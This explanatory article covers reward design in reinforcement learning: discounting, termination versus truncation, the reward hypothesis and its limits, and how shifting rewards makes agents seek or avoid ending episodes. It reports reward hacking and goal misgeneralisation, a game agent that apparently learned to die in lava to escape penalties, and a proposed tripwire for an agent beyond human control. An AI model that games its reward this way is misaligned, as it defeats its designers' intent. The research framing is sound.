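# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how rewards and penalties specify goals, and how agents learn without them

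## Rewards, returns and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. The program receives a number after each action and, over many attempts, adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to train language models. In each case the designer specifies the task mostly through these numbers and the rules for when an attempt ends. If the designer gets either wrong, the program is trained on a different task, often without the designer noticing.

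### States, actions and rewards

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything outside its direct control is the *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent observes the environment's current *state* and chooses an *action*. One step later the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. A penalty is a negative reward. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, and a problem set up this way is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

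Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment, even when a robot's own hardware computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must therefore not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know a good deal about how the reward is computed.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives the action to take, or a probability for each possible action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step on. Most work discounts that sum:

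G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, the discount factor has two effects. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also makes early rewards worth more than late ones, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goal sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.99, that chance is 1 in 100, and the agent can expect to last about 100 steps.

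### How an episode ends

In an *episodic* task, such as a board game or a run through a maze, the interaction is divided into separate attempts called *episodes*. Each episode ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state*, and its outcome does not affect how the next one starts. A *continuing* task, such as controlling an industrial process, has no natural end.

A designer can often describe the same task either as a series of episodes or as one endless run. In pole-balancing, a standard exercise, a cart has to move back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. One designer might give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up and end the episode when it falls. Another might treat the task as endless, with discounting, and give a reward of 0 while the pole is up and −1 for each fall. Sutton and Barto point out that in both versions the agent maximises its return by keeping the pole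 up for as long as possible.

One formula for the return can cover both episodic and continuing tasks if the designer treats the terminal state as an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the sum is 3 either way. Ending an episode is therefore equivalent to giving the agent zero reward from then on.

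### A corridor with a goal and a pit

Six cells lie in a row, with a pit at the left end and a goal at the right end. The agent starts next to the pit, four steps from the goal, and can move one cell left or right at each step. Every step, including the last, gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal adds 10, falling into the pit adds nothing, and both end the episode. There is no time limit, so the agent can move back and forth between the middle cells forever. The discount factor is 0.99.

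The three courses open to the agent have these returns:

- walking straight to the goal: −1 − 0.99 − 0.99² + 0.99³ × (10 − 1) ≈ 5.8
- stepping into the pit: −1
- wandering for ever: −1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − … = −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100

The last figure agrees with the reading of γ as a chance of stopping, since the agent would then take about 100 steps on average, each with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives the highest return, ending in the pit the second highest, and wandering by far the lowest. This order depends on the reward per step.

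Whether the agent prefers the goal to the pit also depends on γ. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and from the start a step in either direction costs 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. With γ = 0.3 the walk to the goal is worth about −1.15, which is less than the pit's −1, because the reward of 10 comes too late to count for much. The two are worth the same when γ is about 0.39. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observe that values under 0.9 are rare when a pre-programmed function supplies the reward. Still, the example supports Murphy's remark that the designer has to choose γ, like the reward function, to fit the desired behaviour.

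### Values and bootstrapping

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An action in a state has a value too, namely the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Since the return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, values obey a one-step equation, the Bellman equation:

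v(s) = the expected value of r + γv(s′)

where s is the current state, r the next reward and s′ the next state. For an agent that always walks right, the equation fills in the corridor from the far end. The cell beside the goal is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The cell before it is worth −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91, the next 6.83, and the start 5.76, the same figure as the sum above before rounding.

A learning agent usually doesn't know how the environment works, so it has to estimate values from experience. The Monte Carlo method plays each episode to the end and averages the returns. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate V(s) after every step, moving it part of the way towards r + γV(s′). The agent hasn't yet seen the rest of the episode, so it uses its current estimate of the next state's value in place of the remaining return, which is called *bootstrapping*.

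The table shows bootstrapping in the corridor. All estimates start at zero, the agent always walks right, and each update sets the estimate equal to its target.

| After walk | Start | Second cell | Third cell | Cell beside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | −1.99 | −1.99 | 7.91 | 9 |
| 3 | −2.97 | 6.83 | 7.91 | 9 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 6.83 | 7.91 | 9 |

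The effect of the goal's reward moves back one cell per walk. Until it reaches the start, the estimate there falls, because the agent has learned only that the first steps carry a penalty.

Monte Carlo estimates don't have this problem, but they vary a lot from one episode to the next and can't be computed until an episode ends. Bootstrapping is usually much more efficient, but any error in the estimate for one state spreads to the states before it. Murphy warns that the estimates can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

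### Truncation and the end-of-episode signal

A terminal state has a value of zero, so the update target on the last step of an episode is r alone. The learning algorithm usually can't tell which states are terminal, so the environment sends an *end-of-episode signal*, a yes-or-no flag that programmers often name "done". When the flag is true, the algorithm drops the term γV(s′), which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero for that step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a discount factor that can vary in this way to express episodic, discounted and average-reward tasks in a single formula.

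Time limits make the signal harder to get right. An agent could wander the corridor for ever, so a designer might stop each episode after 100 steps. Stopping an episode for a reason outside the task, before the task has ended, is called *truncation*. The agent could have received more rewards after its last state, so the algorithm should still bootstrap from that state's estimated value.

If the code raises the "done" flag anyway, the target for the last step of wandering is −1, the same as for stepping into the pit. Over the full 100 steps, the discounted rewards sum to −63.4, but the true return of wandering is −100. The difference of 36.6 is the discounted penalty for the wandering that the time limit cut off.

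Programmers made this mistake for years. Gym, long the standard library of practice environments, had a single "done" flag for both kinds of ending and recorded the reason in a separate field that many users never read. In July 2022, its maintainers found that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known deep learning method, handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The library and its successor, Gymnasium, now return two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". In the pole-balancing environment in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, "terminated" becomes true when the pole falls too far, and "truncated" becomes true after 500 steps.

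Handling time limits correctly can matter a great deal. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Some time limits are part of the task, so running out of time is a real termination. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent's input must then include the time remaining, because otherwise two situations with different futures look identical to it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the practical difference between termination and truncation with a car race. If the race terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash. If the race is truncated at that point instead, the agent learns to drive as though it continued,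 which is safer but slower over those laps.

### Intention, reward and learned behaviour

An agent's "goal" can mean what the designer wants, what the reward function ranks highest, or what the trained agent does, and these can all differ. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call them the ideal, design and revealed specifications. In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The designer writes a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot then does with a real mug, which may differ from both the formula and what the designer wants.

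Knox and Stone, who study how people train agents by giving them rewards, call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return and "task optimal" if it does what the trainer wanted. They report many cases in which an agent did well by the first standard and badly by the second.

In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. Any policy that eventually gets out, whether after ten steps or ten thousand, earns a return of exactly 1, so the reward gives the robot no reason to escape quickly, which is what the designer wanted.

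The corridor has a less obvious mismatch. If the agent were a real robot, its owner would probably consider falling into the pit the worst outcome and aimless wandering only a waste of electricity. But under this reward, falling into the pit scores 99 points higher than wandering. Nobody will notice as long as the agent reaches the goal, but an agent moving at random from the start reaches the goal before falling into the pit only one time in five.

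An agent can also learn to behave badly when nothing is wrong with the reward. An agent that keeps an estimate for each direction might fall into the pit once and then walk to the goal twice. Its estimate for stepping left from the start is then −1, and its estimate for stepping right, as in the second row of updates in the table, is −1.99. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate from now on, it will step into the pit in every episode and never correct the error. Murphy notes that the convergence guarantees for methods of this kind hold only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so designers commonly make it act at random a small fraction of the time.

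Safety researchers distinguish two such failures. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, the agent does well on a flawed specification without doing the intended task. In goal misgeneralisation, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it, the system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to undesired results in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes specification gaming as a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation as a gap between the design and revealed objectives. It reserves "goal misgeneralisation" for behaviour that remains coherent, which excludes the agent stuck at the pit because it has simply learned badly.

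An agent's behavior may not show which gap caused the failure. If an agent steps into the pit every time with γ = 0.99, it has failed to learn the behavior that scores highest under its objective, and more exploration would help. With γ = 0.3, stepping into the pit is the behavior that scores highest, so the designer has to change the objective.

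## Which goals a reward function can express

Changing the objective only helps if some reward function expresses what the designer wants. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed in 2004 that one always does. His *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past can affect the reward.

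### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A designer prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, the first always produces the better gamble over histories. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest observation and action.

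Without that last restriction, four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s would be enough. After each step, the designer could set the reward equal to the change in how good the whole history is. But computing such a reward can require remembering everything that has happened.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A person can't rank a job near ageing parents against a job abroad, and a small pay rise for either doesn't settle it |
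| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A diner prefers soup to salad, salad to fish, and fish to soup |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A person prefers a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000 |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A parent would like an extra £100, but refuses any gamble for it that could cost a child's life, whatever the odds |

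In the independence row, each gamble in the second pair gives a 25% chance of playing the matching gamble from the first pair and a 75% chance of nothing. Many people make the choices shown in that row. Bowling and colleagues don't count this behaviour against the hypothesis, because a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it irrationally.

Their own addition is a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two possible futures, and t a single step that could come before either. Putting t first must multiply the strength of the preference between A and B by a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are. With u for how good a prospect is, and t·A for the step t followed by A:

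u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

A step can therefore weaken or remove a preference, but it can't create or reverse one. An office worker who wants coffee only after asking for it breaks this axiom, because the request creates the preference. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives this example and another in which serving food earns a reward only if the server's hands were clean.

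Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward r and discount γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The value of every history h then obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the designer prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected value is higher. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, but here it follows from the preferences. To derive it, let B in the fifth axiom be the empty history, in which nothing happens and whose value is zero, and define r(t) as the value of the step t alone.

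The preferences determine the discount, γ, as well as the reward. If one cup of coffee is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, then γ for that step is 0.9. If nothing after a step matters, its γ is 0 and it ends the episode. The preferences fix everything about the reward except its scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the goal, but adding a constant to every reward would change how long histories compare with short ones. Within one environment, though, quite different rewards can have the same best policy.

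### Tasks with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a fixed environment, with its states and discount factor given, and let the designer describe a task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should tie for the highest value from the start state (a looser version only asks that each beats every unacceptable policy)
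- a partial ordering of policies, in which some might be great, some good and some to avoid
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, so that the designer can also rank different ways of reaching a goal

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, or a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

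Two rooms are enough to show the problem. A robot turns left or right in room 1, then left or right in room 2, and the episode ends. The designer accepts "always left" and "always right" but neither mixture. The reward can depend only on the room and the turn, so the designer has four numbers to choose, L₁, R₁, L₂ and R₂. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
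| left, left | L₁ + L₂ | yes |
| right, right | R₁ + R₂ | yes |
| left, right | L₁ + R₂ | no |
| right, left | R₁ + L₂ | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are. If the designer makes the acceptable policies tie for the best return, all four policies tie. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies L₂ and R₂ by γ. The task breaks the fifth axiom, because turning left in room 2 is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

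In another of their counterexamples, which is less worrying, a designer might insist on a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward collected from the start state onward can enforce that. Bowling and colleagues rule out such demands from the outset because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce.

The impossibility also disappears if the designer wants only one specific policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other. They still think a task should include an ordering of all policies, because in complex environments a learning algorithm rarely finds the best one, and the reward then has to rank the policies it does find. In the corridor, a large enough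 penalty for the pit would rank it below wandering, as the owner wants, so the problem there was a poor choice of reward.

### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a reward function for a task or shows that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. The designer can compute these weights before choosing any rewards, so the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve a system of such inequalities in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

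For a set of acceptable policies, the program maximizes the margin between them and the unacceptable ones. If the largest margin is above zero, the solution is a reward function for the task. If it is zero, as in the two rooms, no such function exists.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so comparing all of them would take too long. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the acceptable policies outperform all the neighbours, they also outperform every other unacceptable policy. This is because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one, and a series that starts outside the acceptable set has to pass through a neighbour to enter it.

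Abel and colleagues ran the test on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward function could express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably a poor guide to what designers want, but the result suggests that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples.

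The algorithm is also limited in practice because the designer must know the environment's rules. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### The case against a single number

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be *incommensurable*, with no common unit for measuring both. A reward function still gives each a number, which commits the designer to a preference, or an exact tie, that the designer doesn't hold. Abel and his colleagues ask researchers to know what they give up by using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon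 rewards.

An agent must still act when its options are incomparable, and a reward at least determines which one it chooses. The objection is strongest when the designer would prefer the agent to leave the choice to a person.

Suppose a taxi has separate rewards for safety, speed and energy use, and its designer has a rule for combining them into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that gives safety strict priority, maximises whichever score is lowest, or maximises speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

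They find similar limits for two other classes of task. One is risk aversion, such as preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The other is what they call modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", where success depends on both what the agent did and what it could have done. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* presents the same three classes as a disproof of Sutton's claim.

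*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the narrower claim that reward functions have difficulty with drives that work as minimum requirements. Having many drives isn't a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them, and if their weights depend on the situation, the state can include the situation.

For example, suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. It prefers a plan that earns 5 and uses 10 to one that earns 8 and uses 12, because the second is over the limit. Now suppose each plan has an even chance of being replaced by a trip that earns nothing and uses 2. The first mixture earns 2.5 and uses 6 on average, and the second earns 4 and uses 7. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the second, and this reversal violates independence.

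### Richer states and several rewards

A designer can make the two-room task expressible by adding memory to the state. If the state in room 2 includes the turn the robot took in room 1, a reward of 1 for matching turns and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of solution to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022).

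A *reward machine* does the same thing more generally. It is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and gives rewards according to its state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then find gold or platinum, and then bring the metal to a market. The machine tracks the agent's progress and gives a reward only at the market, 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. Standard learning algorithms work once the machine's state is added to the agent's state. But because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can't express a reward that depends on counting how many times the agent has visited a place, as *Reward Machines* (2020) notes.

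Adding memory can fix only violations of the fifth axiom. The other four axioms are necessary even when the reward can depend on the entire history, so adding memory cannot make a single reward express the taxi firm's energy limit.

Using several rewards overcomes some of these limits. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if its value reaches a set minimum on every reward. In the two rooms, one reward could be +1 for turning right in room 1 and −1 for turning right in room 2, and a second reward could be the opposite. If both totals must be at least zero, "always left" and "always right" pass with 0 on each, while each mixture falls below zero on one of them. Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as each one differs from every unacceptable policy in how often it takes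 some action in some state. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) allows for strict priorities by dropping the continuity axiom and keeping the others. The reward becomes a list of numbers, and the agent compares totals in order, looking at the second number only if the first ones tie. If one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else. But an agent with this objective would sacrifice any amount of the second for the slightest gain in the first, so a taxi might never leave the depot because driving carries some risk.

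These alternatives require more computation. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that build up values one step at a time, and therefore work with most existing algorithms. With some ways of combining rewards, the best action depends on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, as Skalse and Abate note for an agent that tries to raise its lowest score.

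### Specifying a task by tests

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026), the designer writes tests instead of a reward function. Each test applies to a whole trajectory. *Pass-fail tests* define success, and *indicative tests* measure progress with a number. The agent must produce trajectories that pass every pass-fail test, so the designer doesn't have to weigh the requirements against each other.

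One experiment uses a simulated two-legged robot that has to run with its torso upright and at least 1.2 units off the ground. The standard hand-written reward combines speed, height and uprightness, and gives height three times the weight of uprightness. A robot trained on this reward stayed upright, but its torso was too low. A robot trained with tests for each of the three measures ran as fast as the first and also met the height and posture requirements.

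The learning algorithm still needs a reward, so the method builds one from the tests. It compares trajectories in pairs and prefers the one that passes more pass-fail tests. If both pass the same number, it checks the tests one by one, starting with those that past trajectories failed most often, then checks the indicative tests. A neural network learns to give higher scores to the preferred trajectories, and a second network divides each score into rewards for single steps.

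The agent therefore still maximises a sum of single-number rewards. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the learned reward only has to lead the agent to some policy that passes the tests, not rank all policies correctly. Across several simulated robot tasks, the method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards when Yu and colleagues paired it with the learning algorithm they designed it for. With another common algorithm, it fell well short on some tasks. It also learned more slowly at first, and the running robot's height, posture and speed fluctuated more. Yu and colleagues built their tests only from quantities that the original rewards used, so the experiments compare ways of combining measures but don't show whether tests help a designer choose the right measures.

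## How the end of an episode acts as a reward

The rule for ending an episode is part of the objective, whether a designer writes rewards by hand or builds them from tests. The agent's reward after the last step is effectively zero, so ending the episode acts as a penalty if the agent would otherwise have collected positive rewards, and as a reward if it would otherwise have collected penalties.

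### Zero as the value of stopping

A terminal state is equivalent to an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever, so ending an episode can act as a reward or penalty that the reward function doesn't include. If the best way to continue from some state has an expected return of 20, an action that ends the episode there lowers the agent's expected return by 20, whereas if that return is −20, the same action raises it by 20.

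In pole-balancing with a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, a fall needs no separate penalty, because with γ = 0.99 the agent already loses up to 100 in later rewards. But if the designer gave −1 per step instead, perhaps to discourage use of the motor, the best policy would be to drop the pole as fast as possible.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Now suppose the designer adds a constant c to every reward. Over an episode of T steps the return changes by

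c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT without discounting. If every policy produces episodes of the same length, every return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was. The same is true of a task that never ends, where every return changes by c/(1 − γ). But if the policy affects T, a positive c favours policies with long episodes and a negative c favours policies with short ones.

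Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call a task "variable-horizon" if trajectories of different lengths are possible from some state, which is typical of tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. In their example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. A similar shift can occur unintentionally when people score an agent generously or when an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations.

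The corridor is a variable-horizon task because walking to the goal takes four steps, falling into the pit takes one and wandering never ends. Adding c to every reward therefore adds about 3.94c to the return for reaching the goal, c for falling into the pit and 100c for wandering. The table shows the results for several per-step rewards, with the goal bonus kept at 10.

| Reward per step | Goal | Pit | Wandering | Best course |
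|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10.0 | −5 | −500 | pit |
| −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −330 | goal and pit tie |
| −1 | 5.8 | −1 | −100 | goal |
| 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 | goal |
| +0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10 | goal |
| +1 | 13.6 | 1 | 100 | wandering |

If a designer raised the step cost from 1 to 5 to make the agent hurry, the agent would learn to jump into the pit. Giving it +1 per step as encouragement would teach it never to reach the goal.

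Heading for the goal is the best course only if the reward per step is between about −3.3 and +0.101. The lower limit, below which the pit is the better choice, depends on the length of the corridor. If the goal were twenty steps away instead of four, that limit would be −0.48, and the agent would do better to enter the pit at the original reward of −1 per step. A step penalty that works in a small test environment can therefore fail in a larger one.

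The designer can cancel the effect of the constant by continuing to add it after the episode ends. If an absorbing state gives a reward of c on every step forever, the return of every policy changes by c/(1 − γ). Adding a single extra reward of γc/(1 − γ) on the last step has the same effect. For the shift from −1 to +1, c is 2 and the extra reward is 198, whether the episode ends at the goal or in the pit. The returns are then about 205.8 for the goal, 199 for the pit and 100 for wandering. Each is 200 higher than the original return, so the original ranking is restored.

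### Early endings in trained agents

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a trained agent that seems to have found a way to end its episodes with little penalty. The agent plays a survival game in which it earns rewards for achievements such as finding a diamond. It also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and gets 0.1 back when the point regenerates. Because the loss comes first, discounting makes the sum of the two slightly negative. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery ten steps later, the net loss is about 0.01.

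Late in an episode, when few achievements remain, the agent can expect little except such losses. Dying from lost health brings a negative reward, but walking into lava ends the episode without one. The agent died in lava in 69.0% of its evaluation episodes. Some of these deaths may have been accidents, but the agent's value estimates support the paper's explanation. The researchers swapped the inventories of early and late observations. In 89.1% of the pairs, both observations had a lower estimated value with the late-game inventory than with the early one, as one would expect if the agent had learned that fewer rewards were left.

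An agent may also end its episodes early without any incentive to. In the teaching gridworld of *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), the agent can reach a pit in four steps or a goal in eight. With γ = 0.95, the pit is the best destination only if its reward is above 7.774. At a pit reward of 5, the agent still went to the pit in all ten runs, because every training episode ended there before the agent could learn the goal's value. The behaviour looks the same whether the pit's reward is above or below the threshold, so the paper recommends computing the optimal policy and comparing it with what the agent learned.

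The opposite problem, in which an agent does little except keep the episode going, is well known in simulated walking. Designers often add a *survival bonus*, a fixed reward for every time step on which the character hasn't fallen. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored the results without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the others. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward and had trouble discovering a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot and never took a step.

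Under the large bonus, walking without falling still earns more than standing still, because the walker collects the same bonus plus a reward for its speed. But Reda and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a walker that fell could lose up to 500 in bonuses, compared with 100 under the smaller bonus. That probably made early, clumsy attempts at walking look much worse than standing.

Some agents can end an episode by declaring that they have finished. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image generator to inspect its picture after each round and either edit it or stop. In the version that worked best, stopping on an incorrect image carried a penalty of 0.5, and stopping on a correct one earned nothing beyond the reward for the image's quality. Adding a bonus for correct stops and a penalty for editing an already correct image made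 stopping worthwhile once the image had an even chance of being correct, rather than only when it was almost certainly correct. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures the model had stopped on an incorrect image that it could still have tried to repair.

### Death in the theory of universal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove general versions of these results for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it exactly. It predicts its next observation by combining the predictions of all programs that might be generating its experience. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up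 to less than 1.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, where dying means making no more observations and taking no more actions. They construct a second environment in which the missing probability leads to an absorbing "death state" with a reward of zero. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because histories that pass through the death state add only zeros. An agent of this kind therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though nobody specified a reward for it.

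Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. The agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if no reward is negative, but takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

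This is surprising because researchers normally treat the zero point of the reward scale as arbitrary. In an endless process, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Here the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive, so it lowers the value of a safe policy more than that of a dangerous one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a numerical example of the effect. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the first reward by ½, the second by ¼, the third by ⅛ and so on. The table compares the two policies before and after subtracting 1 from every reward.

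| Rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, death worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 and 1, death worth 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1, death worth −1 per step | 0 | −1/3 |

Subtracting 1 makes the risky policy better. In the last row, the designer has added an explicit death state and lowered its reward along with the others, which puts the safe policy ahead by 1/3 again. Martin and colleagues point out that this works because the designer can shift an explicit death reward with the other rewards, which isn't possible with the implicit zero.

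They also suggest using the effect as a tripwire against an agent that improved itself beyond human control. A designer might give a powerful agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it was able to. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Such an agent would have reason to destroy itself by any available means, even if that endangered others.

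Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent might then assume the worst possible rewards from that point on. If the lowest possible reward is zero, this gives the same values as the death interpretation. If rewards can be negative, the values differ, because the cautious agent expects the lowest possible reward at every later step instead of zero. Shifting all the rewards also shifts this worst case, so it no longer makes the agent seek death.

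A learning agent also can't observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger along the path it takes shrinks towards zero, however dangerous that path is, because it makes observations only while it survives. It may still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Agents in ordinary episodic training avoid this problem because they start again after each failure, and the learning algorithm can detect the failure from the end-of-episode signal.

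### Time limits treated as terminal states

The signal can also wrongly indicate a failure, for example when the code treats a time limit as a terminal state. An agent that was collecting positive rewards is then treated as if it had died, and one that was receiving penalties as if it had escaped them.

Pardo and colleagues show what this does to behaviour in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 in the top-right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom-left. Moving costs 1, staying in place costs nothing, and each episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99:

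- An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending, and couldn't see how much time was left, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there.
- An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy if the three-step limit is part of the task.
- An agent that bootstrapped from its last state at the time limit went for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the limit exists only for training.

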